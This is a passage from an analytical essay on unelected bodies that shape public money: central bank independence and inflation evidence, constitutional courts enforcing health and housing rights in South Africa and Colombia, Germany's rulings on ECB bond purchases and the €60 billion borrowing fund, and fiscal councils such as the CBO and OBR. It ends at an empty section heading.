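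A more basic objection is that a country's dislike of inflation may lead it both to create an independent central bank and to keep inflation low. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that this dislike comes mainly from the financial sector, and that independence lasts only where banks are able and willing to defend it. Posen scored countries on how effectively their banks could oppose inflation. A country gained one point if banks could combine lines of business such as lending and securities, as much as one point if an agency other than the central bank supervised them, and one point if it had a federal constitution. Posen then subtracted the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belonged to different parties, since lobbying on a national issue is easier when there are fewer parties.

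Across 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989, those with a score one standard deviation higher tended to have annual inflation 1.3 points lower. Once Posen included this score, legal independence had no significant effect. The early correlations could therefore have another cause, though not necessarily the one Posen proposed. Federal constitutions and party systems may affect inflation for reasons unrelated to banks, and 17 countries are too few to separate many explanations. Campillo and Miron (1996), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, also found that independence mattered little, but gave more weight to openness to trade and the government's need for tax revenue.

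Comparing each country with itself before and after a reform answers part of the objection, because it removes the influence of any lasting national dislike of inflation. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) did this in *Long run inflation* for 134 countries between 1972 and 2023, using an index of legal independence that runs from 0 to 1. Inflation in one year tends to carry over into the next, so a reform's effect builds over time. In their main estimate, about 64% of a change in inflation carries over each year, which makes the long-run effect 1/(1 − 0.64), or roughly 2.8, times the initial one. Raising the index from 0.25 to 0.75 eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10 in developing ones, with most of the effect occurring within ten years.

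These effects are large, but extreme cases account for much of the average. When the researchers left out years with inflation above 50%, the estimated long-run effect across all countries fell by more than half. National attitudes can also change, and a government newly determined to lower inflation may reform its central bank and cut its deficit in the same year. To allow for this, Athanasopoulos and colleagues predicted independence from earlier independence, reforms in neighbouring countries and loans from the International Monetary Fund, and the effect remained. But IMF loans usually come with demands for budget cuts, which may on their own lower inflation, so this check isn't decisive.

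Baumann and colleagues studied 60 countries from 1998 to 2010 and found almost no effect of central bank independence on inflation. Inflation fell by 2.3 points in countries whose central banks were independent throughout and by 1.0 point where they never were. After adjusting for past inflation, political institutions, political instability and the central bank's openness, the researchers estimated that eleven years of independence raised inflation by 0.01 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.48 to 1.50, so a useful reduction remains possible. Stracca's *The Great Moderation at 40* (2025), which compares 37 advanced economies, also finds no significant effect of independence, though countries with better overall institutions did better.

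The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. The data of Baumann and colleagues begin after most rich countries had ended high inflation, while those of Athanasopoulos and colleagues include the 1970s and 1980s. Independence could have helped bring inflation down but made little visible difference once it was low. But Nagel reports that when researchers split countries by income, some find an effect only in rich countries and others only in poor ones.

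It also matters whether politicians respect the law. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors found that reforms reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on politicians' power. A likely reason is that rulers with few limits can ignore the central bank, while rulers with many already had less freedom to create inflation. Where reform worked, government spending tended to rise, perhaps because politicians sought another way to satisfy the same demands. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (2025), found that reforms restrained the growth of the money supply, most strongly in democracies. They used the same index as Athanasopoulos and colleagues, however, so the two results aren't fully independent. In a policy brief of the same year, Jung and colleagues cite a finding that about 10%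 of 118 central banks faced political pressure in an average year of the 2010s, including some with strong legal protection.

Nagel concludes that independence lowers inflation if the law protects the bank, its leaders use that protection, and the public wants stable prices. A central banker could be expected to say this, but the conclusion is reasonable. The size of the benefit is much less certain than advocates of independence usually imply. Lowering inflation may also eliminate jobs, and Posen cites evidence that at least as many are lost where the central bank is independent as where it is not.

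### What the mandate leaves open

Defenders of independence often say that elected politicians choose the goal and central bankers only choose the means. In the Bank of England's December vote, the target ruled out many interest rates but couldn't decide the matter by itself. All nine members had the same target, forecast and data, but they split 5–4, with Bailey changing sides after voting to hold rates in November. The two camps were only a quarter of a point apart, and nobody proposed a rate of 1% or 7%.

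They disagreed partly about the forecast and partly about a value judgement. A committee can return inflation to 2% quickly, with more unemployment, or slowly, with higher prices. In the inflation-bias model, that choice is the weight λ on output, and the chancellor does not set its value in the letter. US law gives the Fed even more discretion, because Congress never ranked employment and inflation.

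Central bankers bring their own leanings to such choices. The political scientist Christopher Adolph studied the careers of central bankers in dozens of countries for *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013). Those who had worked in private finance tended to deliver lower inflation than those who had spent their careers in government. He also found that governments of different parties appoint different kinds of people, so elections still influence monetary policy, but more slowly and less visibly. This needn't be a fault, since governments couldn't appoint Rogoff's conservative banker if all candidates had the same preferences. But it does mean that choosing the members is part of setting policy, and that a mandate can't make a committee neutral.

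Van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, takes the criticism further. The financial crisis pushed central bankers far beyond their earlier instruments, goals and expertise, and their mandates gave little guidance on the new questions. A 2% inflation target doesn't determine whose bonds a central bank should buy, whether it should help a government whose borrowing costs are soaring, or how much a rise in house prices matters. Van 't Klooster doesn't want to abolish independence, and argues that delegating political choices can be permissible if it serves the government's ultimate economic aims, which makes it important to know what those aims are.

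One reply is that independence is a matter of degree, so politicians can take back particular decisions without taking back control of interest rates. Diessner argues in *The Politics of Monetary Union and the Democratic Legitimacy of the ECB* that a democracy can never fully separate central banking from politics, whatever the law says. In Britain's bond purchases, for example, the Bank of England's committee decided how much to buy, but the chancellor authorised a ceiling and agreed that the Treasury would cover any losses.

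Some evidence suggests that politicians could take back quite a lot of control over central banks. Posen reported in *When central banks buy bonds* (2010) that only two legal protections predict low inflation. One prevents a government from dismissing the governor without cause, and the other prevents it from forcing the bank to buy its bonds. If that is right, a legislature could give its central bank much more detailed instructions without losing the benefit of independence. This argument applies less well to the ECB, whose instructions are in a treaty.

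### Who gains from lower rates and bond purchases

Researchers can now measure who gains when interest rates change, although a narrow remit is supposed to keep central banks out of decisions about distribution. *Monetary Policy and Inequality* (2023), by Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, uses records of the whole Danish population from 1987 to 2014. Denmark ties its currency to its neighbours', so its interest rates largely follow decisions made abroad, which makes it easier to separate the effect of rates from the state of the Danish economy. Over two years, a rate cut of one percentage point raised disposable income by less than 0.5% for the poorest, about 1.5% for those in the middle and more than 5% for the richest 1%. The rich gained more because they own more shares and property and borrow more.

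Critics such as Wachtel and Blejer, in *A fresh look at central bank independence*, similarly argue that buying government bonds on a massive scale made rich owners of assets richer, while poorer savers with bank deposits earned next to nothing. But Bunn, Pugh and Yeates, economists at the Bank of England, found that British monetary policy from 2008 to 2014, which included interest-rate cuts as well as bond purchases, benefited households broadly in proportion to what they already had, so standard measures of inequality hardly changed. For the euro area, Lenza and Slacalek (2018), two ECB economists, found that bond purchases slightly narrowed the income gap, because many of the people who got jobs as a result were poor.

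These studies compare the policy with a world in which the central bank did nothing and the recession was worse. A critic may prefer to compare it with a different rescue, such as tax cuts for the poor. That choice was open to parliaments but not to central banks, and central bank independence may have made it easier for parliaments to leave the rescue to the central banks.

Taxpayers have a stake as well. The Bank of England sent the Treasury more than £120 billion in profits from its bonds while interest rates were low. Since rates rose in 2022, the Treasury has paid tens of billions back to cover losses. Sums like these would normally go through a budget debate. Bailey (2026), in *The institutional form of independent central banks*, accepts that both monetary and financial policy have distributive effects. Bailey's defence is that central bankers aim at something everyone shares, the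 value of money, and don't set out to favour any group. This distinction between affecting distribution and having it as a goal holds up fairly well for interest rates, but less well when the central bank has to choose which assets to buy or which firms to restrict.

### More tasks since 2008

After the financial crisis, legislators gave central banks much more to do. The Bank of England took over bank supervision in 2013, along with a new duty to limit risks to the financial system as a whole. The ECB began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014. Several central banks have since considered climate change in their decisions. The Bank of England did so because the chancellor added it to the committee's instructions in 2021.

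In the Columbia speech, Bailey argued that independence means something different for these tasks. Monetary policy has one main tool and a target anyone can check, while financial stability, roughly the absence of crises, has many tools and no numerical target. A regulator who prevents a crisis can't easily prove it. The measures also fall on identifiable firms, which lobby against them, and often require changes in legislation, which involves ministers. The lobbying grows as memories of the last crisis fade, although quiet times are when banks should be building up their defences. Bailey concluded that independence in this area is "not robust enough".

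Posen anticipated part of this problem in 1995. He gave bankers' opposition to inflation a lower score where the central bank supervised them, because banks that quarrel with their supervisor are less likely to defend its independence. By this reasoning, a wider remit could turn a central bank's main supporters into opponents and weaken it even in its original task. Nagel recalls a related warning from Otmar Issing, the ECB's first chief economist, that overburdening central banks might eventually erode their independence.

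Bailey proposes putting price stability and financial stability under one objective, the value of money. Price stability protects what a pound will buy, and financial stability would protect its face value, so that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another. OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey’s rethink of central bank independence needs one more step* (2026) welcomed this as a broader defence of independence than the usual argument about inflation.

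The idea explains well why central banks supervise ordinary banks, whose deposits are most of the money people use. It is a weaker explanation for why they worry about investment funds and private lenders, whose customers know they may lose money. Bailey admits that such firms take up more of the agenda than banks do at the Financial Stability Board, an international body he chairs. His reason is that these firms depend on banks for cash, so trouble can spread from one to the other. That is true, but almost any part of the economy can harm a bank if it borrows enough. An objective that covers everything connected to money would be simple to state but would hardly limit anybody.

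Interest-rate policy meets Tucker's requirement for a clear goal reasonably well, but financial stability meets it poorly. Bailey leaves open how far an independent central bank should go, and says central bankers have a greater duty to explain themselves where the goal is less precise. Explanation helps, but it can't replace a decision by legislators about which risks the central bank should accept and on whose behalf.

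### Germany's ruling on the ECB's bond purchases

On 5 May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tried to enforce the boundary between monetary policy and economic policy, which the treaty leaves mostly to national governments. The case concerned the ECB's programme of buying government bonds, which had begun in 2015 to raise inflation that was too low and had by then reached more than €2 trillion. A group of German citizens had complained that the programme was economic policy. The German court had asked the European Court of Justice for its view, and in 2018 the European judges upheld the programme.

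The German judges ruled, by seven votes to one, that the European court had reviewed the programme so loosely that its judgment had no force in Germany. They objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation aim against the side effects on public debt, savings, pensions, house prices and weak companies that survived on cheap credit. Unless the ECB's council showed this within three months, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part. The judges did not find that the purchases amounted to illegal financing of governments.

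The ECB supplied documents on its deliberations, and the German parliament voted in July that the documents were sufficient. The purchases continued, and in 2021 the court rejected a request to enforce the ruling further. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for defying the European court, and dropped them after the German government promised to respect that court's authority.

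The ruling therefore produced an explanation but no change in policy. It could be called a success, because the judges got the reasons they had asked for. They had also asked the ECB to balance the interests of savers, homeowners and governments against its inflation goal, although the treaty doesn't say how much any of these should count. The court was trying to keep an unelected body within a narrow remit, but it required that body to make more of the judgements that a narrow remit is meant to leave to elected politicians.

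## Constitutional courts and claims on public budgets

Constitutional courts, including the German one that told the ECB to consider savers and pensioners, have no money to give out, but their rulings can move large sums. When somebody brings a claim, the judges decide what the right in question requires and compare that with what the state has done. If the state has fallen short, they order a remedy that a ministry, hospital or insurer has to fund.

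How much the judges decide depends on how strict their test is and how detailed a remedy they order. The constitutional courts of South Africa and Colombia have both enforced a right to health care since the 1990s, but in very different ways.

### South Africa's test of reasonableness

Under South Africa's 1996 constitution, everyone has a right of access to housing and health care, but the state need not provide either on demand. It must take "reasonable" measures, "within its available resources", to realise these rights over time. A separate clause forbids refusing anyone emergency medical treatment.

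Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed man of 41 with incurable kidney failure, relied on the emergency clause in 1997. The state hospital in Durban had 20 dialysis machines, enough for about 60 patients, and was already treating 85. It gave automatic access to people whom dialysis could cure, but took chronic patients only if they were fit for a transplant, as about 30% were. Soobramoney had heart disease and had suffered a stroke, so he didn't qualify, and he could no longer afford private treatment.

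Soobramoney lost his claim to dialysis. In *Soobramoney v. Minister of Health*, the court's president, Chaskalson (1997), read "emergency" to mean a sudden catastrophe, which excluded a chronic illness. That left the general right to health care, and nobody had suggested that the hospital's guidelines were unreasonable or that doctors had applied them unfairly. Dialysis twice a week cost about R60,000 a year, and a hospital that treated Soobramoney would have to treat everyone in his position. The provincial health department was already heading for an overspend of R700 million. Chaskalson wrote that courts should be "slow to interfere with rational decisions taken in good faith". Another judge, Albie Sachs, added that rationing is part of a right to health care because many people hold the right at once and draw on the same resources. Young and Lemaitre (2013), in *The Comparative Fortunes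 of the Right to Health*, note that Soobramoney died three days after the judgment.

Three years later the government lost a housing case. Irene Grootboom and her neighbours had left a waterlogged shack settlement near Cape Town. Some had been on the waiting list for a subsidised house for seven years. They built shelters on private land reserved for low-cost homes. In May 1999 the authorities evicted them and bulldozed and burned the shelters, leaving the residents on a sports field under plastic sheeting.

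A lower court ordered the state to shelter the children and their parents. In *Government of the Republic of South Africa versus Irene Grootboom*, Yacoob (2000), writing for a unanimous Constitutional Court, set that order aside. It would have given parents a stronger claim than childless or elderly people in equal need, and children might have become "stepping stones to housing". Yacoob also declined to define a minimum core, a basic level of provision that a United Nations committee says every state owes to everyone. Some people needed land, others a house or a loan, and the court didn't have enough information to set a single minimum.

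Yacoob instead asked whether the housing programme as a whole was reasonable. Judges applying this test ask whether the programme is coherent, whether it has the staff and funds it needs, whether officials are carrying it out properly and whether it leaves out any significant group. A programme that helps more people each year can still fail the test if it does nothing for the most desperate. Judges don't ask whether the government could have spent the money better.

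The government's programme failed on that last point, because it built permanent houses but offered nothing to people who had no shelter in the meantime. The Cape Town area needed about 206,000 homes, and construction was outpacing new demand by only 2,000 a year, so the backlog would have lasted about a century. The court declared that the programme must include relief for people in crisis and devote a reasonable part of the housing budget to it, but let the government decide the amount.

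Grootboom and her neighbours gained little directly from this. Yacoob pointed out that thousands of people who had stayed in the old settlement were no better off, and that a special order for the claimants would put them ahead in the queue. The claimants did get a separate offer of a site with basic services, but had to return to court when officials failed to honour it. The national government added an emergency housing programme in 2004, but Grootboom still had no permanent house when she died in 2008.

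The Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group, won a more specific order in 2002. It wanted public hospitals to offer nevirapine, a drug that lowers the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby at birth. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Minister of Health versus Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), the medicines regulator had approved the drug and the manufacturer had offered it free for five years, yet the government confined it to two research sites in each province. Public doctors elsewhere could not prescribe it, although private doctors could. The judges agreed that pilot sites were sensible for working out testing, counselling and infant feeding, but asked what would happen in the meantime to mothers who gave birth elsewhere. According to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*, a summary by a network of human rights groups, the court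 told the government to make the drug available in hospitals and clinics, provide counsellors and take reasonable steps to extend testing. The court again refused to recognise a minimum core.

Cost probably explains much of the difference between this case and Soobramoney's. A free drug that a nurse gives at birth takes little away from other patients, whereas each extra dialysis patient costs R60,000 a year and takes up a place on a machine. But testing and counselling weren't free, and the judges still committed the government to expanding both.

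### Colombia's individual claims

Colombia's 1991 constitution lets anyone ask any judge to protect a fundamental right, through a claim called a tutela. The judge has ten days to decide (ESCR-Net, 2009), and an official who disobeys the order can go to jail. The constitution describes health care as a public service that the state must organise, so it isn't obvious that an individual can sue for it. But from 1992 the Constitutional Court allowed tutelas for health care if a person's life or dignity was at stake. In one early case it ordered an eye operation for a destitute man who would otherwise have lost his sight.

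A 1993 law then made health insurance compulsory. Insurers, most of them private, receive a fixed sum per member and must provide the treatments on an official list. Employees and their employers pay contributions, while the state pays for the poor, whose list was originally about half as long. In 1997 the court ruled that a patient could also claim an unlisted treatment if a doctor had ordered it, the patient's life or physical integrity depended on it, and the patient couldn't afford it but the state could. The insurer could recover the cost from a public fund. Judges soon stopped requiring patients to prove they couldn't pay, but insurers kept their right to reimbursement.

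This gave insurers a reason to let patients sue them. An insurer could reliably recover its money for surgery or a laboratory test that wasn't on the list only if a court had ordered it. Some insurers also refused treatments that were on the list, hoping a judge would order them and the fund would pay a second time. Colombia's ombudsman sampled 5,212 tutelas from 2003 to 2005 and found that 56.4% were for services to which the patient was already entitled.

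Young and Lemaitre report about 344,000 tutelas in Colombia in 2008, of which 41.5%, or roughly 143,000, concerned health. By comparison, South Africa's Constitutional Court decided 411 cases of every kind between 1995 and 2011. Colombian insurers' requests for repayment rose from fewer than 5,000 in January 2002 to almost 30,000 by 2005. The public fund fell behind on repayments, insurers delayed paying hospitals, and many hospitals went bankrupt, especially public ones that served the poor. Litigation was only part of the cause. Corruption also contributed, and the state paid some of the highest medicine prices in Latin America.

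Many people would have died without these orders, but the benefits didn't go mainly to the poorest. The most common type of case came from members of the contributory scheme claiming treatments on their own list, and these members had a longer list to enforce. Young and Lemaitre also see a bias towards middle-class patients, who were better at using the legal system. Spending on court-ordered treatment rose while preventive care did not grow.

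### Judgment T-760

In July 2008 the Constitutional Court joined 22 of these claims, chosen to represent the system's recurring failures, and treated them as evidence about the system as a whole. *Judgment T-760/08* (Cepeda Espinosa, 2008) found that defects in regulation were violating the right to health and ordered the authorities to correct them. Lawyers call this a structural remedy, an order to reform an institution instead of compensating or treating one person.

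The regulator had to clarify the list of treatments, update it at least once a year, and give reasons for each addition or removal. It had to merge the children's lists by October 2009 and draw up a timetable for merging the adults' lists, which the 1993 law had promised by 2001. If the regulator missed the October 2009 deadline, poor children would automatically get the full list. To discourage litigation, the judges also ruled that an insurer that wrongly refused an unlisted treatment and then lost in court would recover only half the cost. Each year the ministry had to report the number of health tutelas and, if it hadn't fallen, explain why.

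Cepeda Espinosa left the design of a different health system to the legislature. He also accepted that the right to health had limits, so the list of covered treatments could exclude most cosmetic surgery, fertility treatment and certain allergy vaccines. Even so, ESCR-Net observes that the general orders looked more like public policy than an ordinary ruling.

Álvaro Uribe's government tried a different solution. In December 2009 it declared a social emergency, which allowed it to legislate without Congress, and in January 2010 it issued ten decrees. Some raised taxes on alcohol, cigarettes and gambling to pay for health care. Others restricted unlisted treatments to what the budget could cover and let patients pay for them out of savings meant for housing and education. The government also planned to fine doctors who prescribed too freely. Patients, doctors and unions protested for weeks.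 In April the Constitutional Court struck down the emergency and the decrees, though it kept the new taxes in force until the end of the year to pay the health system's debts.

The judges had annulled an attempt to limit the effects of their rulings, so a critic could fairly say that they were judging their own case. But the president had bypassed the legislature, and so was poorly placed to complain about unelected judges. In 2011 Congress passed its own reform, which largely followed the direction the court had asked for, and in 2015 it passed a statute recognising health as a fundamental right.

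*Realizing the Fundamental Right to Health through Litigation* gives the most detailed account of what followed. It is favourable, and was written by Arrieta-Gómez, a lawyer who helped the judges prepare T-760. The share of Colombians with health insurance rose from 83% in 2008 to almost 96% in 2016, with little difference between rich and poor. The regulator merged the children's lists in 2009 and the adults' in 2012, two years earlier than the government had said was possible. Price controls on medicines, which began in 2013, had saved about $1.5 billion by September 2017, according to the health ministry.

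The trend in claims is less encouraging. Health cases fell from 38% of all tutelas in 2006 to 24% in 2014, then rose to 33% in 2017. The newer cases were more often about waiting times, transport and home care than about refusals of treatment. The court rated compliance as high on merging the lists and medium on giving patients information about insurers. It was still supervising the ruling in January 2025, when it found that the government was paying insurers too little per member.

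The rise in insurance might have happened without the judges, because a 2007 law had already set a deadline for universal coverage. Their influence is clearer in the merging of the lists, which Arrieta-Gómez reports the government had wanted to postpone until everyone had insurance. Merging the lists also did more for the poor than any other part of the ruling, and no individual claim could have achieved it.

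### Germany's €60 billion ruling

Constitutional judges can also stop a government from spending. Germany's constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit, meaning its borrowing after allowing for the state of the economy, to 0.35% of GDP a year. Parliament can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the state's control. It did so during the pandemic, and by the end of 2021 the government had €60 billion of unused emergency borrowing authority. A new coalition moved this authority into a fund for climate and energy projects by amending the 2021 budget, and opposition members of parliament challenged the move.

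On 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the amendment void. Parliament hadn't adequately shown how climate projects would help to overcome the pandemic emergency. The government also couldn't save up emergency borrowing for later years, because permission to borrow covers only the year for which parliament declares the emergency. Finally, parliament had passed the amendment in January 2022, after the budget year it amended had ended.

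Nobody had to carry out a remedy, because the authority to borrow ceased to exist. Ministers, not the judges, decided who would lose the money. Over the following weeks they ended a subsidy for electric cars with almost no notice and planned to withdraw a tax break on farm diesel, after which farmers blocked roads with their tractors.

A numerical limit leaves judges less room for interpretation than a right to health care does, but this case depended mainly on the wording, particularly on how closely the borrowing had to be linked to an emergency. The court gave parliament some latitude on that question, provided that it explained its reasoning, and required a fuller explanation as the emergency became more distant. The same court had asked the ECB for an explanation in 2020, and courts applying reasonableness review ask much the same of a housing ministry. The judges had more power over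 the budget here because they could enforce the requirement by cancelling a budget measure.

### The case for letting judges do this

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judicial review is easiest to defend when it helps groups whom the political process shuts out. Maskin and Tirole's model, in which judges need not please a majority, supports a similar conclusion. Babies at risk of HIV can't vote, and neither can the future taxpayers whom Germany's borrowing limit is partly meant to protect.

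The argument applies less obviously to Grootboom, because the poor were a majority in South Africa and had elected the government. But families living on a sports field were a small part of that majority, and a minister probably wins more votes with finished houses than with tents. The argument fit Colombia poorly until 2008, because the people most able to sue weren't those politicians had neglected most.

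Courts also make governments give reasons. Soobramoney's case revealed how many machines the hospital had, how many patients each nurse looked after and which rules decided who was treated. A parliament can pass a health budget without anyone having to justify excluding a particular patient. Sachs thought that rationing without principled criteria would be easier to challenge in court, so the possibility of a lawsuit may encourage hospitals to write their criteria down.

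Finally, judges can say that they are enforcing somebody else's decision. The people who wrote South Africa's constitution chose to include rights to housing and health care, and Yacoob insisted that these rights do not "exist on paper only". The objection that they cost money would also apply to the right to vote or to a fair trial.

### The case against

The best-known objection is the democratic one, that unelected judges overrule the people's representatives when they strike down a law. Alexander Bickel, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, called this the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in 1962. Jeremy Waldron put the objection more sharply in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He argued that people who all take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights require, and that a vote among citizens or their representatives gives everyone an equal say in settling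 the matter. Judges also settle their disagreements by voting, but only a handful of people take part.

Waldron limited his argument to societies whose legislatures work reasonably well and whose citizens generally care about rights. It may not apply to Colombia, where the authorities had missed a statutory deadline by seven years and left the list of treatments out of date for about a decade. The objection doesn't fully apply to the German ruling either, because the judges were holding one parliamentary majority to a limit that a two-thirds majority had added to the constitution in 2009.

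A more practical objection is that lawsuits are a poor way to divide a budget. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the example of a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether one museum should get a particular Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne, and every other picture raises the same problem, so nobody can divide the collection fairly by hearing arguments about one picture at a time. Fuller called such problems polycentric and thought courts badly suited to them. Public budgets are polycentric on a far larger scale. If a claimant wins a place on a dialysis machine, the patient who loses that place isn't in court and may never find out.

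South Africa's judges dealt with this problem by refusing to favour the claimant, which left people like Grootboom without a home even though they had won in court. Colombia's judges at first accepted the problem, then addressed it in the T-760 ruling, which considered everyone in the health system. This required them to set deadlines, redesign incentives and supervise a ministry for years. Such structural remedies are fairer to people who haven't sued, but they give the court a role more like a government's.

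Judges consider only the part of the budget that a case concerns. In T-760, Colombia's Constitutional Court could ask whether the health system was financially sustainable, but not whether the next billion pesos would do more good in schools, because nobody had sued about schools.

Judges also seem to do more than apply a text. South Africa's constitution was more explicit than Colombia's about health care as an individual right, yet its judges gave individuals less. Colombia's constitution called health care a public service, but its judges treated it as a personal claim and enforced it tens of thousands of times a year. South Africa's constitution mentions available resources, which explains some of the difference, but Colombia's judges also accepted that resources were limited. Much of the difference must come from what each set of judges thought a court should do.

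### Trustees with a broad remit

Constitutional judges are trustees in Majone's sense, and clearer examples than central bankers are. A judge who followed the government's wishes would be no use to someone suing the government. Judges also have to work out for themselves what the constitution meant, because they cannot ask the public that made it, whereas a central banker can ask a finance minister to clarify the inflation target.

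Constitutional courts also have the broadest remit of the four kinds of body. A central bank has a few instruments and cannot set rents or buy medicines. Arbitrators who rule on a question that nobody submitted risk having their award set aside, and a fiscal council can't order anything. But almost any law or item of public spending may come before a constitutional court once the constitution includes rights to housing, health care and social security. The court also interprets the constitution that defines its own powers. If it reads those powers too broadly, no higher court can correct it, and politicians can respond only by slow or drastic means, such as amending the constitution or changing the judges.

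Judges do face some limits. They have to wait for someone to bring a case, although Colombia's court can choose from hundreds of thousands of tutelas a year. They must publish their reasons, and they depend on others to fund what they order. South Africa's judges also restrained themselves by declining to define a minimum core and leaving ministers to decide how much to spend. Their successors could drop those restraints without a change in the law. It would be harder, and perhaps impossible, for a central bank committee to give itself a new instrument by reinterpreting its statute.

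Tucker argued that agencies should not make big distributive choices, and a court that enforces social rights would have trouble meeting the same standard. The best defence is that the constitution's drafters had already made the choice. Germany's drafters did so to within a hundredth of a per cent of GDP. Words like "adequate housing" and "reasonable measures" settle much less. Judges who apply them are roughly in the position of the official in the cake model if society had told him to divide the cake fairly without saying what "fair" meant.

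## Bodies that advise but cannot order: fiscal councils and revenue-sharing commissions

Germany's constitutional court cancelled €60 billion of borrowing authority with a single ruling, whereas a fiscal council that objected could only have published a report saying so. Such reports still sometimes lead finance ministers to rewrite a budget. In 2022, a British chancellor who announced his fiscal plans without one was out of office three weeks later.

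### How a forecast changes a budget

A government that wants to cut taxes gains from an optimistic growth forecast, because it makes the cut seem affordable. By the time the expected revenue fails to appear, the cut is law and the minister can blame bad luck. Few people can tell whether that excuse is true, but a fiscal council gives them an independent forecast in advance. The minister may still prefer a rosier one, but the press and the opposition will ask why, and lenders may charge the government more interest. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, describe this as making irresponsible choices more politically damaging rather than preventing politicians from making them.

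A council that cannot give orders has influence only if outsiders trust it more than they trust the minister, see its figures before the decision is final, and take notice of them. Bach (2020), in *Fiscal councils' impact on promoting transparency and accountability in public finance management*, surveyed 18 councils in the European Union and found only limited evidence that communicating better with the public made governments more accountable.

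The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), founded in 1974, works for the legislature. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director, and either chamber can vote to remove the director. The CBO projects the federal budget under existing law and estimates what most bills would cost, but makes no recommendations. In March 2017, it estimated that a Republican bill to replace Barack Obama's health care law would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Party leaders withdrew the bill eleven days later. In May, the House passed a revised version before the CBO had finished a new estimate, and the effort failed in the Senate in July.

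Legislators can also measure a bill against a different baseline from the one their fiscal council normally uses. In 2025, Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue. Against that baseline, the bill reduced deficits by about half a trillion dollars over ten years, while against the CBO's usual baseline it added more than $3 trillion. The CBO published both figures, and Congress passed the bill.

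Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is more closely involved in preparing the budget, because the Treasury uses its forecast as the official one. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) sets out the timetable for the Budget of 28 October 2026. On 20 July, the OBR gave the incoming chancellor, John Healey, a first assessment of the public finances. By 8 September, it had completed an economic forecast that excluded new policies. The Treasury sent its draft package on 25 September, and a week later Healey received a forecast that included it. The OBR (2026) also reports that it asked departments for more information about, or changes to, many of their draft costings. Much of its influence therefore comes before publication, when a minister can still drop a measure that saves less than hoped.

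The OBR's forecast constrains a chancellor most when she is close to breaking a fiscal rule. In March 2025, according to Investment Week's *OBR fiscal outlook has 'deteriorated' since October* (2025), higher debt interest and weaker tax receipts had turned Rachel Reeves's £9.9 billion margin into a £4.1 billion shortfall. Reeves closed the gap partly with welfare cuts affecting three million families. Labour MPs forced the government to abandon the largest of those cuts that summer. A change in the OBR's forecast had put those families' benefits at risk, although the OBR itself had taken no money from anyone. The forecast had this effect only because Reeves had chosen the rule and left a thin margin. In November 2025, Reeves announced that the OBR would judge compliance once a year instead of twice, so that a small change in a spring forecast wouldn't require another round of cuts.

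Healey responded to bad news differently. In October 2026, the margin fell by more than £8 billion to £15 billion (Investment Week, *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock*, 2026), and Healey largely accepted this. Freedman (2026), in *The icebergs ahead*, called the forecast the one part of a budget that governments can't control, and read this one as a list of decisions the government had put off. A forecast can evidently reveal such delays without making the government act.

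In the European Union, most fiscal councils exist because of EU law. A 2011 directive and further rules in 2013 required governments to have independent bodies monitor their fiscal rules, and a 2024 directive strengthened the councils' position. Beetsma and colleagues counted 39 councils worldwide at the end of 2016, two thirds of them in Europe and two thirds founded after 2007. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the government must base its budget on an independent forecast. Elsewhere a common arrangement is "comply or explain", under which a government may ignore the council if it gives its reasons in public. Beetsma and colleagues thought its results were mixed.

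### Whether councils make budgets more realistic

The same researchers compared budget forecasts with results in 27 EU countries. Governments tended to expect better budget balances than they got, and the average error was about 0.7% of GDP smaller where a council existed. For forecasts of economic growth, the difference was little more than 0.1 percentage points. We would expect this pattern if councils matter, because banks and international organisations also publish growth forecasts, but few others forecast the government's budget.

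Countries with councils may always have been more careful, which could distort a simple comparison, so the researchers compared each country with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year. The estimated reduction in optimism stayed at 0.74% of GDP, but with a standard error of 0.53, so the true effect could well be zero. The evidence on accuracy was slightly stronger. With a council, the typical error in either direction was smaller by 1.1% of GDP, or about two thirds, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

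They also looked at 35 national rules limiting deficits or spending. Compliance improved by about 1.1% of GDP where there was a council. Governments missed the median deficit limit by only about 0.5%, so an improvement of that size would turn a typical breach into compliance. Once the researchers allowed for errors in the budget forecast, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that councils improve compliance mainly by making forecasts more realistic. Stricter fiscal rules, however, went with more optimistic forecasts. A minister who has to show that next year's deficit will be under a limit has more reason to exaggerate revenue.

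The main weakness is that a government may found a council in the same year that it decides to repair its finances, and many European governments did both after the debt crisis. Comparing a country with itself over time removes lasting differences between countries, but it cannot separate the council's effect from the effect of that decision. Beetsma and colleagues looked for something that affected whether a country had a council but did not otherwise affect its budget, and found nothing suitable. Councils that EU law imposed on reluctant governments might provide a fairer test, but there were too few to analyse separately.

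Fiscal councils probably make budget forecasts somewhat more accurate, but nobody has shown it conclusively. The Council of the EU records that Austria's fiscal council checked official forecasts from 2005 to 2023 and found no systematic bias. But Austria has had such a council since 1970, so it may have removed any bias long ago, or there may never have been much to remove.

### Tax cuts without a forecast

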